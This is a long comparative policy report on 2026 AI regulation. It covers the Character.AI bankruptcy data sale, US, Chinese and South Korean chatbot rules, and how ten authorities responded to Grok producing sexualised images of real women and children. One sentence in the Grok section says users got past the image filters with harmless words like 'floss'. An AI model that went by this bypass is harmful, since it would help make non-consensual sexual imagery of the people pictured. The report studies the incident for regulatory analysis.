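The sale covered more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the data included some users' conversations about self-harm and eating disorders with characters that posed as therapists or doctors. It also included profiles, IP addresses and the risk scores that Character.AI had given to users it flagged. In Senate testimony a year earlier, Garcia (2025) described a chatbot's memory as capturing "a psychiatric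 profile of our kids".

The attorneys general pointed out that Character.AI's privacy policy had said the company did not sell personal information for money. They complained that the buyer would not have to follow that policy. Duncan (2026), in *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats*, adds that the buyer would not have to honour requests to delete data. In Britain or the EU, a buyer would have to consider such requests because the GDPR applies to whichever company controls the data.

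American bankruptcy law has a narrower safeguard. If selling personal data would conflict with the company's privacy policy, the court must appoint a consumer privacy ombudsman and consider the sale's effects before approving the sale. The court appointed an ombudsman here at the states' urging.

The first bidder for the app, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, had existed for one day when Character.AI chose its offer as the starting bid. The contract named no parent company or investors. The company later disclosed that a New York investment firm, Octave Advisors, was behind it. The ombudsman and the Justice Department's bankruptcy watchdog then withdrew their objections to its role as lead bidder, Giella reports.

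Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of over $32 million, up from its original offer of $10 million. The price, which also covered the brand and the AI models, was less than $2 per US account. Disney won a separate licence to some of the company's technology and other intellectual property for $20 million.

*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company's own statement, says that users' information will move with the app so that they can keep their chat histories, but that the buyer will not receive the accounts or data of under-18s. This improves on the terms the states had attacked. But the company can exclude only the children it knows about, so it would probably still transfer the conversations of a 14-year-old who registered as an adult.

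Character.ai's buyer says it is committed to the company's privacy standards, but adults need to be able to enforce that promise. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reported on 3 December that state regulators were still resisting the deal. The sale needed court approval, and the judge had scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December.

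### Federal rules on images, data and information

The Take It Down Act of May 2025 is the main federal law on AI-made sexual images. The Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of a person without their consent, including realistic AI-made ones. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The FTC enforces the removal rule.

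The Act mainly covers services on which users share material with others, so it does not address private conversations. It punishes people for publishing an image or threatening to do so, but not for making one. Civil liberties groups have warned that people could use false requests to get lawful material removed. A platform that removes an image in good faith is protected from liability even if the image turns out to be lawful, which gives it an incentive to remove images before checking them. The counterargument is that victims cannot wait for a court while an image spreads, though Congress could have reduced the risk of wrongful removal by giving people a way to appeal.

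The federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA) requires parental consent before a service collects personal data from a child under 13, if the service is aimed at children or knows the user is under 13. The FTC revised its COPPA rule in 2025, and companies had until April 2026 to comply with most of the changes. They now need separate parental consent before disclosing a child's data to most third parties, and the FTC said this includes giving the data to another company to train AI. They also cannot keep the data indefinitely.

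These rules would have limited what Character.AI could do with its youngest users' data, but they would not help the girl in the example, who is 14.

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies (Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI) to explain how their companion chatbots affect children. It asked how they test for harm, enforce age limits and make money from users' engagement. The orders are compulsory, much like eSafety's notices in Australia. But the FTC used a power meant for studies, so it would have to open a separate case to penalise anyone.

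### Bills in Congress and the attempt to override state laws

The GUARD Act, which senators from both parties introduced in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors and require companies to check every user's age. The Senate version of the Kids Online Safety Act would give social media and similar services a duty of care towards minors. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse.

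Both bills have become part of a dispute over whether states or Congress should regulate AI. Companies say that 50 sets of state rules are expensive to follow. States reply that Congress has offered little to replace them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

President Trump then tried to act without Congress. In December 2025 he signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and officials to draft a federal law that would override them. The draft was to exempt state laws on child safety. This exemption covers only what the administration recommends to Congress, so it does not stop the Justice Department from suing over a chatbot law, and Congress can ignore it.

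An executive order alone cannot cancel a state law. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that six months later, states were "increasingly" regulating AI despite the president's warning. Bonta and 23 other attorneys general also opposed an attempt by the telecoms regulator, the Federal Communications Commission, to override state laws under its own powers (California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025)).

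Three proposals in 2026 would have had Congress do it:

- **House draft, June:** Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a three-year override (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). It concerned state laws on AI development, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026).
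- **White House offer, June:** The administration offered to support the Kids Online Safety Act, federal age verification and a law against unauthorised digital replicas of people in return for blocking state AI laws (Stan (2026), in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*).
- **Senate draft, September:** Negotiators combined an override with a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

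The House draft would probably have left SB 243 in place, since that law regulates companies that offer chatbots to the public. A company could still have argued that a rule about what a chatbot may say amounts to a rule about how to train it. An explicit exemption for child safety would resolve that question if it also covered general-purpose chatbots.

By early December 2026, Congress had not overridden the state laws. Democrats will control both chambers from January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) still expect the patchwork of state rules to survive, although a federal standard is possible.

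### Free speech and age checks

A requirement to tell users that a chatbot is AI is more likely to survive a First Amendment challenge than a ban on "manipulative" conversation. Courts usually allow the government to require short factual notices, but a judge may find the term "manipulative" too vague, or see the ban as a rule about which opinions and emotions a chatbot may express. Washington's law could therefore be more useful than California's and also easier to challenge.

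Age checks raise the same privacy objection as in Britain, and they would deter some adults from asking a chatbot about their sexuality or an illness. Free-speech groups objected to the White House's June offer, which included federal age verification. Supporters reply that shops already check ages and that a company has to know which users are children to protect them. In June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornography sites to check ages. The ruling only partly supports their case, because the court relied on the states' power to keep sexual material from children, and most chatbot output is lawful for children to read.

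California tried to avoid the problem by giving its extra protections only to users whom a company "knows" to be minors. Adults are spared an age check, but the rule gives companies a reason not to find out which users are minors. Another state law, the Digital Age Assurance Act, should reduce that incentive from January 2027. It requires phone and computer operating systems to ask for the user's age when someone sets up an account, and to send apps an age range. An app that receives the age range will count as knowing the user's age. No one has to show an identity document, so a child who sets up her own phone can still lie. But a parent who sets it up for her could give every chatbot on the phone the correct age range.

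## China and South Korea: rules for companion chatbots, labels and personal data

Unlike the United States, China and South Korea have national rules written specifically for AI services. China regulates one type of service at a time and has had rules for companion chatbots since 15 July 2026. South Korea passed a single general law, the AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026 and contains little about companion chatbots.

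### China's rules on human-like AI

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, issued the rules for companion chatbots with four other agencies on 10 April 2026. Geopolitechs' *China Rolls Out Interim Regulations on AI Human-Like Interaction Services* includes an English translation. The rules cover AI services that imitate a person's personality, thinking and way of communicating to provide "continuous emotional interaction". They exclude customer service, work assistants, educational tools and similar products that do not provide this interaction.

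The difficult cases are study or writing tools that users gradually start confiding in. Before the rules were final, the legal scholar Hong Yanqing proposed a test, which Singer and Sheehan (2026) describe in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them*. A conversation would count as emotional if it met two of three conditions: the AI actively recognises the user's emotions, the results affect its replies, and it has a "structured empathetic style". The final rules contain no such test.

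A provider must not cater to users excessively, make them emotionally dependent or damage their real relationships. It must tell users they are talking to AI, remind them after every two hours of continuous use how long they have been using the service, and let them leave without trying to prolong the conversation. These duties protect adults too, whereas most rules in other countries concern children or suicide.

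Companies may not offer virtual partners or relatives to anyone under 18. Other covered services need a guardian's consent if the user is under 14. When a company identifies a user as a minor, it must normally switch the service to a minors' mode with time limits and regular reminders of the real world. Guardians must be able to receive safety alerts, see a summary of the child's use, block particular characters and limit spending.

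A company must also assess its own safety measures and send a report to the provincial internet regulator. This is required when it launches a service or adds companion features, and again when it reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The rules therefore cover small apps from the start, unlike Canada's bill. App stores must check that the assessment exists before listing an app. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* points out that emotional dependence is not a separate category in the assessment, although it is the main risk the rules address.

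### What changed from the draft

The final text differs considerably from the Cyberspace Administration of China's draft of December 2025.

| | Draft | Final rules |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Human-like AI that interacts emotionally with users | Only "continuous" emotional interaction |
| User who threatens suicide | A person takes over the chat, and the company contacts a guardian or emergency contact | The company provides help and contacts a guardian or emergency contact |
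| Minors | Guardian's consent for emotional companionship | No virtual partners or relatives, and consent for other covered services under 14 |
| Older users | No imitation of their relatives | Guidance and risk warnings |
| Training AI on users' chats | Separate consent for any chat data | Separate consent only for sensitive personal information |
| Fines under the rules themselves | None | Up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) |

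The human takeover would have required trained staff at all hours. Singer and Sheehan also cite the scholar Jeremy Daum's objection that a stranger suddenly joining a conversation the user thought was private could make a crisis worse. Dropping the takeover requirement was probably right, but the duty to contact a guardian could also make a crisis worse, because it makes no exception for children whose distress comes from their parents.

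Protection of minors became stricter in one respect, because a parent can no longer consent to a 16-year-old having a virtual partner. It became looser in another, because a 14-year-old no longer needs parental consent to use a companion that is not a partner or relative.

The draft also appears to have required companies to report to the authorities any users who posed a major safety risk. The final version refers instead to risks in the service, and requires companies only to act on them and keep records.

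### Registration, labels and personal data

China's rules for companion chatbots add to its 2023 rules on generative AI, the *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法*, issued by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). The 2023 rules require services offered to the public that could influence opinion or mobilise people to pass a security assessment and file details of their algorithms. In practice, the main chatbots need the CAC's approval before launch.

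In 2024, TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, issued guidance that had companies test a model on a sample of questions it should refuse and another of questions it should answer. The model had to refuse at least 95 per cent of the first group and no more than 5 per cent of the second. Without the second limit, a company could pass by making its chatbot refuse anything sensitive.

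Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated text, images, audio and video. The label must be visible or audible, and hidden data in the file must identify the company that made the material. Platforms must check for the hidden data and warn users when they find it. People can still crop out a visible label and strip the hidden data, though the rules forbid this.

China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 also applies to companion chatbots. It treats information such as health records, and all data about children under 14, as sensitive. Companies generally need separate consent to use sensitive data. The companion rules add a right to copy and delete chat records.

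The privacy law also matters because of its penalties. The small fines in the companion rules apply only where no other law sets a penalty, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). A serious breach of the privacy law can cost a company 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of annual turnover.

### China's counterpart to a safety institute

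No single Chinese body does the work of the British institute. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which appeared in February 2025, presents itself as China's counterpart. This coalition of universities and research organisations, including Tsinghua University and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, mainly represents China in international discussions and has no power to demand access to a model.

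The compulsory testing happens elsewhere, with TC260 writing the technical standards, companies testing their models against them, and the CAC reviewing the results. This gives China a legal means of keeping a model off the market, which Britain lacks. But the tests began as a way to control what chatbots tell the public, and they do little to measure whether a model could hack a company's network or escape its developer's control. TC260 has started to broaden its work, and in its 2025 safety framework it listed dependence on human-like AI among the risks.

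### Evidence from the first months

The largest companies responded by withdrawing their customised AI characters. ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen, which have roughly 345 million and 166 million monthly users, did so around 15 July, two weeks after Tencent's Yuanbao. Someone who works on AI content safety told the Southern Metropolis Daily (2026) that the companies had not finished the new security assessments. ByteDance moved the business to Maoxiang, its separate companion app, by directing its users there.

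Many adults in China lost chatbot characters they had talked to for years, some modelled on dead relatives. ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes a woman who cried for days over the loss of her AI boyfriend. The rules made companies responsible for millions of characters that users had created, and closing the feature was cheaper than checking them all. Virtual partners remain legal for adults, so the rules did not require companies to remove them.

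Smaller apps adapted less. A month after the rules took effect, reporters tested eight companion apps for the Beijing News' *AI陪伴新规满月* (2026). On six, anyone could dismiss the minors' mode pop-up and continue as an adult. The other two required a name and identity number but did not check the user's face, so a child could enter an adult's details.

China's national identity system should make age checks easier than in Britain or Australia, but checking an identity number does not confirm who entered it. One girl in her last year of junior high school had four accounts, three of them registered with the identity numbers of her parents and sister. She used the app for two or three hours a day during term and at least five in the holidays.

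The minors' mode in one app also failed to prevent romantic role-play. It limited use to two hours a day and shut children out overnight, but a character still played along when a reporter spoke to her as a lover, and called him "husband". Eight apps are a small sample, and some may have improved since August.

Regulators have acted mostly through campaigns. Shanghai's internet regulator reported removing more than 14,000 user-made characters and acting against over 18,000 accounts in a campaign before the rules began (Maynard, *China's Anthropomorphic-AI Rules and the Removal of Companion Chatbots*). In July the CAC started a four-month national campaign that included checks on how children enter and leave the minors' mode (Southern Metropolis Daily). The Shanghai totals measure enforcement activity, and neither regulator has shown that fewer children now depend on chatbots.

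Unclear terms make compliance harder. Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing, argues that companies have no measurable standard for when they are encouraging addiction or when a user's emotions require them to step in (Feng 2026, *拟人化互动服务之变*). Dong and Wang (2026, *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*) add that the rules identify vulnerable people too crudely and should also consider their mental state. For example, a depressed 30-year-old may need more protection than a contented 70-year-old.

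### Child protection and censorship

The article that bans chatbots from encouraging suicide also bans content that harms the nation's "honor", contradicts "core socialist values" or spreads "historical nihilism", the official term for accounts of the past that challenge the Communist Party's. Training data must respect the same values. Companies must satisfy the same regulator on both child safety and political content.

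The rules could also make people more cautious in private. Users must register, and companies must keep network logs and, under other regulations, verify users' identities. Someone who confides in a chatbot about a protest or a banned book has good reason to worry about who could read the conversation.

The CAC said in its official explanation that human-like AI had great potential in areas such as care for children and older people, but also endangered minors' health, people's lives and the security of online information (Cheng, 2026, *告别"赛博恋人"？*). Huang Wenhong, a researcher at a government-affiliated institute, told Science and Technology Daily (2026) that the rules set safety limits without slowing development. Xin (2026), in *价值嵌入与程序防御*, gives a more substantial defence, arguing that American law leaves the relationship up to the user and intervenes only in extreme cases, while China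 recognises that users are vulnerable and builds values into the design.

The defence is persuasive about dependence, because American laws leave adults largely unprotected from it, but it leaves open who chooses the values. The CAC's explanation lists information security beside children's health, so censorship is plainly one purpose of the rules. That doesn't make the child protection a pretext, because many of the duties closely resemble California's. Another country could adopt the break reminders, the easy exit and the ban on virtual partners for children without the political clauses.

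### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, after more than four years of competing bills. Much of the Act promotes the AI industry. The Ministry of Science and ICT, which enforces the Act, also aims to promote the industry.

The strictest duties apply to "high-impact" AI: systems that could significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights in listed fields such as healthcare, energy, transport, hiring, loans, public services and the assessment of schoolchildren. A company must manage the risks, keep a human in charge, document its safety measures and, as far as technically possible, explain the system's results. The company decides whether its system qualifies, but can ask the ministry to confirm.

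Companies must also tell users in advance that a product uses generative or high-impact AI, and label generative AI output. Realistic synthetic images, audio and video need a label people can clearly recognise, while hidden, machine-readable marks can be enough for other material. These duties apply only to companies that provide AI products, so a user who posts a deepfake without a label does not break this law.

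Developers of very large models must assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, monitor safety incidents and report the results to the ministry. The threshold is 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training, ten times the EU's, and a model must also meet further criteria. The 400-billion-parameter model in the EU example would use about a third of that amount. When the Act took effect, officials acknowledged that no model in the world yet qualified.

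A company faces a fine of up to 30 million won (about $20,000) if it fails to tell users about the AI, does not appoint a required local representative or disobeys an order from the ministry. The government promised not to impose fines for at least a year, until late January 2027, and to investigate only exceptional cases, such as deaths, during that time. There is therefore no record of penalties from which to judge compliance.

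### Privacy and sexual deepfakes in South Korea

The AI Basic Act leaves personal data to the Personal Information Protection Commission. In April 2021, almost two years before Italy blocked Replika, the commission fined Scatter Lab, the company behind the companion chatbot Lee Luda, 103.3 million won. Scatter Lab had trained the chatbot on private messages that about 600,000 people had submitted to its other apps, mostly for relationship advice. Some of these people were children under 14 whose parents had not consented.

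The commission can also act quickly against foreign companies. In February 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its chatbot in South Korea after the commission raised concerns. The commission found that DeepSeek had sent users' data to companies in China and the United States without consent. Downloads resumed in late April, after DeepSeek changed its privacy policy. This case produced a result faster than most AI laws have, as did the Garante's case against ChatGPT.

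South Korea handles sexual deepfakes through criminal law, which the National Assembly toughened in September 2024 after a wave of cases in schools. Making or distributing a sexual deepfake of someone without consent now carries up to seven years in prison, and prosecutors no longer have to prove that the maker meant to distribute it. Knowingly possessing or watching one carries up to three years, which goes further than the British and American offences described earlier.

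South Korean police arrested 682 people for deepfake sex crimes in 2024, and 548 of them were teenagers. Long prison sentences may do little to deter a 15-year-old who thinks of the images as a joke, so schools and the companies that supply the tools also have a part in prevention. The AI Basic Act's labels would not help much, because a labelled fake can still humiliate the person in it.

### Complaints from both sides

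Korean start-ups complain that the AI Basic Act is vague and that they have to comply before their foreign competitors face similar laws at home. When the industry group Startup Alliance surveyed 101 AI start-ups in late 2025, 98 per cent had no system for complying. The ministry responded with the grace period, guidelines and an advice desk. This response is reasonable when a small company does not know whether its product is high-impact, but it is less convincing for the duty to tell users about AI, which costs little to meet.

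Civil society groups, including the lawyers' association Minbyun, think the Act protects too few people. Its duties mostly benefit "users", who are often the hospital or bank that buys a system rather than the patient or borrower assessed with it. The Act bans no uses of AI, unlike the EU's, and exempts systems used only for defence or national security. The government replies that it wanted to regulate as little as possible and can add rules later. The groups have the better argument on the largest models, because no model met the Act's threshold, so the rules for those models could not protect anyone.

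China moved much faster than South Korea, taking 200 days from publishing the draft to putting the rules into force, partly because the CAC can issue rules without a vote in a legislature. Chinese companies had only three months to prepare for the final version, while Korean companies had about a year and could lobby elected politicians in the meantime. China's rules are also far more detailed on companion chatbots, but both countries left important terms to be defined in later standards or guidelines.

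The maximum fines are similarly small under both sets of rules, so enforcement depends on other powers. The CAC can order a service to close and app stores can remove it, which explains why companies with hundreds of millions of users acted before the deadline. The Korean ministry can also order a company to stop or correct a violation, but it has promised restraint.

The app in the opening example would face very different duties in the two countries. In South Korea, the company would have to tell the 14-year-old that she was talking to AI, and the privacy commission could examine how it used her data. In China, the app would probably break the rules by agreeing for weeks that she was worthless, because they forbid content that harms users' dignity or may cause extreme emotions in minors. Once she clearly said she intended to hurt herself, the company would have to contact her guardian or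 emergency contact, though it might be unable to if she had given a false name for that person, as she had given a false year of birth.

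## The Grok image incident: one event under many laws

Around New Year 2026, people on X used its chatbot, Grok, to undress real women and children in photographs, and many of the resulting images appeared in public threads. Ten authorities in nine jurisdictions responded by applying online-safety, privacy, consumer or criminal law, or by blocking the service. By early December, only Canada's Privacy Commissioner had published full findings, and no authority was known to have fined X or Grok's developer, xAI, over the images.

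### From an edit button to a scandal

The most detailed timeline is in the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.'s and X.AI LLC's compliance with PIPEDA* (2026). Grok has been able to make images since August 2024. In spring 2025 xAI let people give instructions to @Grok, an account on X that replies in the same thread. In July it introduced Grok Imagine, a model that better preserved a person's face when altering a photograph. On 23 and 24 December it added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including pictures of other users.

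Some users found that harmless words such as "floss" got their requests past the filters. X and xAI said they became aware of the problem on 28 December. The @Grok account posted an apology that day for a sexualised image of two girls who looked between 12 and 16 years old.

The companies started searching for such images immediately but took 11 days to change the tool. On 8 January xAI stopped @Grok from answering requests that would sexualise identifiable people, and limited the account's image functions to paying subscribers. On 14 January it applied the same block to the two other versions of Grok (the chatbot built into X, and the separate app and website).

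The difference between the versions matters in law because anyone can see what @Grok posts in a public thread, while images from the other two stay private unless the user shares them. The new button linked public and private use. A user who clicked it on X went to Grok's own website, where the software altered the picture, and could then post the result on X.

### How many images?

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, including more than 23,000 that showed children. Nobody has a complete count, so the group extrapolated from a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images Grok produced in that period. The figure for children is based on roughly 100 images in the sample, so chance alone could make it a fifth too high or too low.

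The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* cites a lower figure of at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. The two estimates are closer than their totals suggest, because they work out to about 270,000 and 200,000 images a day and the lower one excludes men and children.

Another non-profit group, AI Forensics, analysed over 20,000 Grok images from 25 December to 1 January. More than half showed people in minimal clothing, and 2 per cent showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger.

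These figures count sexualised images, not all of which are illegal. A fake picture of a woman in a bikini, for example, is humiliating but does not break the law everywhere. X told the Canadian commissioner that by 6 March it had removed 126 posts containing child abuse material or non-consensual intimate images after reports from users in Canada, but that number leaves out images that nobody reported. xAI said it had no reliable way to produce a figure for the separate Grok app.

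### Ten authorities compared

The table counts days from 28 December 2025, when the companies say they learned of the problem. It gives each authority's first formal step, except for eSafety, whose entry is a letter.

| Authority | Power used | First step | Days | Main demand | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris prosecutors | Criminal investigation | Widened an existing case, 2 January | 5 | Evidence | No known trial |
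| European Commission | Digital Services Act | Order to preserve records, 8 January | 11 | Keep Grok records, then show that X had managed the risks | Formal case open since 26 January |
| eSafety, Australia | Online Safety Act 2021 | Letter to X, early January | Under 14 | Explain the safeguards | No known penalty |
| Indonesia | Blocking | Blocked Grok, 10 January | 13 | Effective safeguards | Lifted the block conditionally, 1 February |
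| Malaysia | Blocking | Blocked Grok, 11 January | 14 | Effective safeguards | Lifted the block, 23 January |
| Ofcom, UK | Online Safety Act 2023 | Investigation, 12 January | 15 | Evidence of compliance | Open, no finding |
| California attorney general | State consumer and criminal law | Investigation, 14 January | 17 | Stop making and sharing the images | No known judgment or settlement |
| Privacy Commissioner, Canada | Privacy law | Investigation, 15 January | 18 | Suspend Grok Imagine | Breaches found in June, suspension refused |
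| ICO, UK | UK GDPR | Investigation, 3 February | 37 | Account for the use of personal data | No known decision |
| Data Protection Commission, Ireland | GDPR | Inquiry, 16 February | 50 | Account for the use of personal data | No known decision |

### Online-safety law: two open cases

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened its investigation a week later. On 3 February it decided that xAI was outside its jurisdiction, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. Ofcom could therefore examine Grok on X but not the separate Grok app, although both run on the same technology.

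Ofcom then tested the product directly, which regulators rarely do. In February and March, its researchers were to use X and Grok through accounts and devices that Ofcom controlled. This did not require the company's agreement.

In October Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content and dropped, for now, the question of whether X had protected children from harmful material. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) says that some accounts without a verified age could reach pornography on X under specific conditions. X fixed this as soon as Ofcom raised it. This fix is the clearest result of the British case so far, but Ofcom says the flaw was not directly related to the reports about Grok. To take the case further, Ofcom has to issue a provisional notice, let X reply and reach a final decision.

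The European Commission's case is about what X did before the scandal. Under the Digital Services Act, a very large platform must assess its risks every year and send the Commission a separate report before it adds a feature with a critical impact on those risks. The Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) lists both duties among those under investigation. The second should be easier to judge, because it depends on whether X sent the report.

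Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual reports assessed Grok. One of them classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X or a "related system", so X could not leave it out of the reports. The treatment of ChatGPT's ordinary conversations depends on the same phrase, "related system", so a decision against X would help to settle both questions.

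Such a decision may take a while. The Commission opened its first case against X in December 2023 and fined the company €120 million two years later. Lecourrier.vn's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026) reports that the Commission accepted X's proposed remedies only in July 2026.

Australia's removal notices can help a woman who finds a fake picture of herself, but they do not change the tool that made it.

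### Privacy law: one finding and two inquiries

Canada's commissioner had the weakest powers of the three privacy authorities but was the only one to finish its case. His office published its findings on 11 June, 147 days after opening the case.

X and xAI argued that their users were responsible. They said that users, who choose the photograph and type the request, collect and disclose the personal information, and do so for personal or artistic purposes that the law exempts. The commissioner rejected this because the companies built the tool, host it and earn money from it, and under their privacy policies they collect users' prompts and images. The companies therefore needed the express consent of the people in the pictures, and they admitted that they had no process for getting it.

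The commissioner also found that a fake picture is personal information even when the body in it is not the victim's, because the image appears to be about an identifiable person. That finding makes privacy law a better fit here than it was for Replika, because a sexual deepfake is itself a misuse of someone's data.

His second finding was that a reasonable person would think the practice inappropriate regardless of the paperwork, since the companies could have added stronger safeguards before launch at a comparable cost. The companies had missed the danger in their own assessments. xAI had rated the occasional generation of sexualised deepfakes as a "low" risk, and X did not update its privacy assessment to include Grok Imagine until March 2026. In that update, X presented the incident as evidence that its response procedure worked.

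The commissioner recommended that the companies suspend Grok Imagine until they could show that their safeguards were sufficient. They refused, but agreed to an annual audit by an independent third party, regular monitoring for new ways around the filters, and quarterly reports with statistics. The commissioner classed the case as unresolved because the companies had described their new safeguards but had not shown that they worked.

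He could not order the suspension or impose a fine. In a statement on the findings, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada said the case showed the need for these powers. Four days after the findings, the government introduced Bill C-36, which would give both powers to a new commission.

The British and Irish authorities already have those powers. The ICO (2026) is investigating xAI as well as X, so it can examine the company that Ofcom cannot. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2026) leads for the EU because X's European company is in Dublin. GRC Report's *Ireland Steps Into Expanding European Probe of Grok & AI-Generated Harm* lists the GDPR duties at issue, including those to have a legal basis, to build data protection into a product and to assess high risks in advance. The Canadian findings suggest that X would have trouble meeting all three, though they are not binding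 in Europe.

### Prosecutors and blocking orders

French prosecutors were already investigating X when they added Grok's images to the case. On 3 February they searched the company's Paris offices. In March, Le Monde reported that they suspected Musk, X's owner, of encouraging the controversy to raise the company's value. If they could prove that he wanted the publicity, the case would be about his intent rather than weak safeguards, but intent is far harder to prove than a missing risk assessment.

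California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation on 14 January and sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter two days later, giving the company five days to show what it was doing. State law let him act directly against the developer without first establishing whether Grok was a social network, a search engine or something else.

Indonesia and Malaysia blocked access to Grok, as European Business Magazine's *EU Opens Formal Investigation Into X Over Grok's Sexualised AI Deepfakes* notes. Malaysia's block lasted 12 days and Indonesia's 22, and each government restored access after the company promised better safeguards. A block protects people only from users inside the country, so someone in London or Texas could still use Grok on a Malaysian woman's photograph. The blocks also cut off people who used Grok for harmless purposes.

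### What changed Grok?

The main changes came on 8 and 14 January, before any authority had made a finding. By 8 January, French prosecutors had widened their case, Ofcom had given X until 9 January to explain, and the Commission was ordering X to keep its records. The changes on 14 January came after the two blocks and the opening of Ofcom's investigation, and on the same day that California opened its own. CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes* attributes X's announcement to this growing pressure.

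That seems right, but the dates cannot show which authority mattered most, or whether any of them mattered more than the press coverage and the risk to X's advertising. They do rule out the Canadian, Irish and ICO cases, which all opened after the second change.

It is also uncertain how well the changes worked. AI Forensics found that the share of sampled images with people in minimal clothing had dropped from over half to nearly 10 per cent by 13 and 14 January. Most of that fall must have come from the first set of changes. X reported a smaller drop to the Canadian commissioner, saying that "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" had fallen by about half, but did not say from what total. According to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), Reuters found that Grok still produced sexualised images even when users said that the people in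 them had not consented.

Regulators had more influence on later changes. In response to the Canadian commissioner's preliminary findings, xAI described improvements to its detection of requests to remove clothing and of images of minors. It had also stopped people without a subscription from using the Imagine section of its app. These gains are modest for five months of work, but they are written down, and the promised audits would make it possible to check them.

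### Why some authorities acted faster

The breadth of a regulator's powers explains very little about how quickly it acts. Ofcom and the Commission can impose very large fines, but neither has reached even a provisional finding about the images. Canada's commissioner, who can only make recommendations, finished first. His weak powers may have helped, because a regulator that is about to impose a huge fine must give the company more chances to reply and expect a court challenge. But they also meant that the companies could reject his main recommendation without legal penalty.

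Speed depended on using a power to act before proving a breach. Indonesia and Malaysia used such a power within two weeks. The Commission could have ordered interim measures, and Ofcom could have asked a court to restrict access to X in an extreme case. Ireland could have tried the kind of emergency order that Italy used against Replika in 2023. None of them took these steps, and after 14 January they had less reason to, because X could say it had already dealt with the emergency.

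Political will explains some of this restraint. Pornography is illegal in both Indonesia and Malaysia, so a block on Grok had few opponents there. Vergnolle notes that European regulators are under intense pressure from the US administration to scale back enforcement of the Digital Services Act. But political will in government does not make an independent regulator act faster. British ministers were plainly angry about Grok and brought a new criminal offence into force within six weeks, while Ofcom's case was still open after almost eleven months.

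Of the possible explanations for how quickly countries acted, the company's presence in a country fits the evidence worst. Ireland hosts X's European company and was the last of the ten to act, while the two governments that blocked Grok did not need X to have a local office. Presence does affect what an authority can do once it acts. For example, prosecutors were able to search X's offices in Paris. Ireland's regulator also has some influence when it chooses to use it. In November, X stopped training AI on information gathered by Grok Bot, a separate AI agent, after the regulator asked it to, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026).

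### The absence of the safety institutes

The Canadian findings and the notices opening Ofcom's and the Commission's cases do not mention any AI safety institute. This is unsurprising, since sexual images are outside the main work of the British and American institutes, and neither could have ordered xAI to change Grok.

It was still the kind of fault that testing before release can find. A few evaluators with a set of ordinary photographs and a list of euphemisms could probably have found within a day that the filters were weak. xAI may not have had enough people to do it. Vergnolle cites internal documents indicating that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when the chatbot had tens of millions of users. Testing the model alone might not have been enough, though. The harm grew because of a button on X and an account that replied in public, which an institute examining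 only Grok Imagine would not have seen.

### The laws that changed

Three changes in the law were wholly or partly responses to Grok:

- Britain brought its offence of creating or requesting a sexual deepfake of an adult into force on 6 February 2026, the date given in SCL's *ICO announces investigation into Grok* (2026), and made it a priority offence under the Online Safety Act.
- Britain also gave ministers the power, in the Crime and Policing Act 2026, to extend the Online Safety Act to chatbots such as the separate Grok app.
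- The EU added a ban on nudification systems to the AI Act, which has applied since 2 December 2026.

Parliament had passed the British deepfake offence in 2025, so the Grok incident affected only when it took effect. Ministers had announced Britain's ban on nudification tools in December 2025, shortly before the incident, so the ban was not a response to it.

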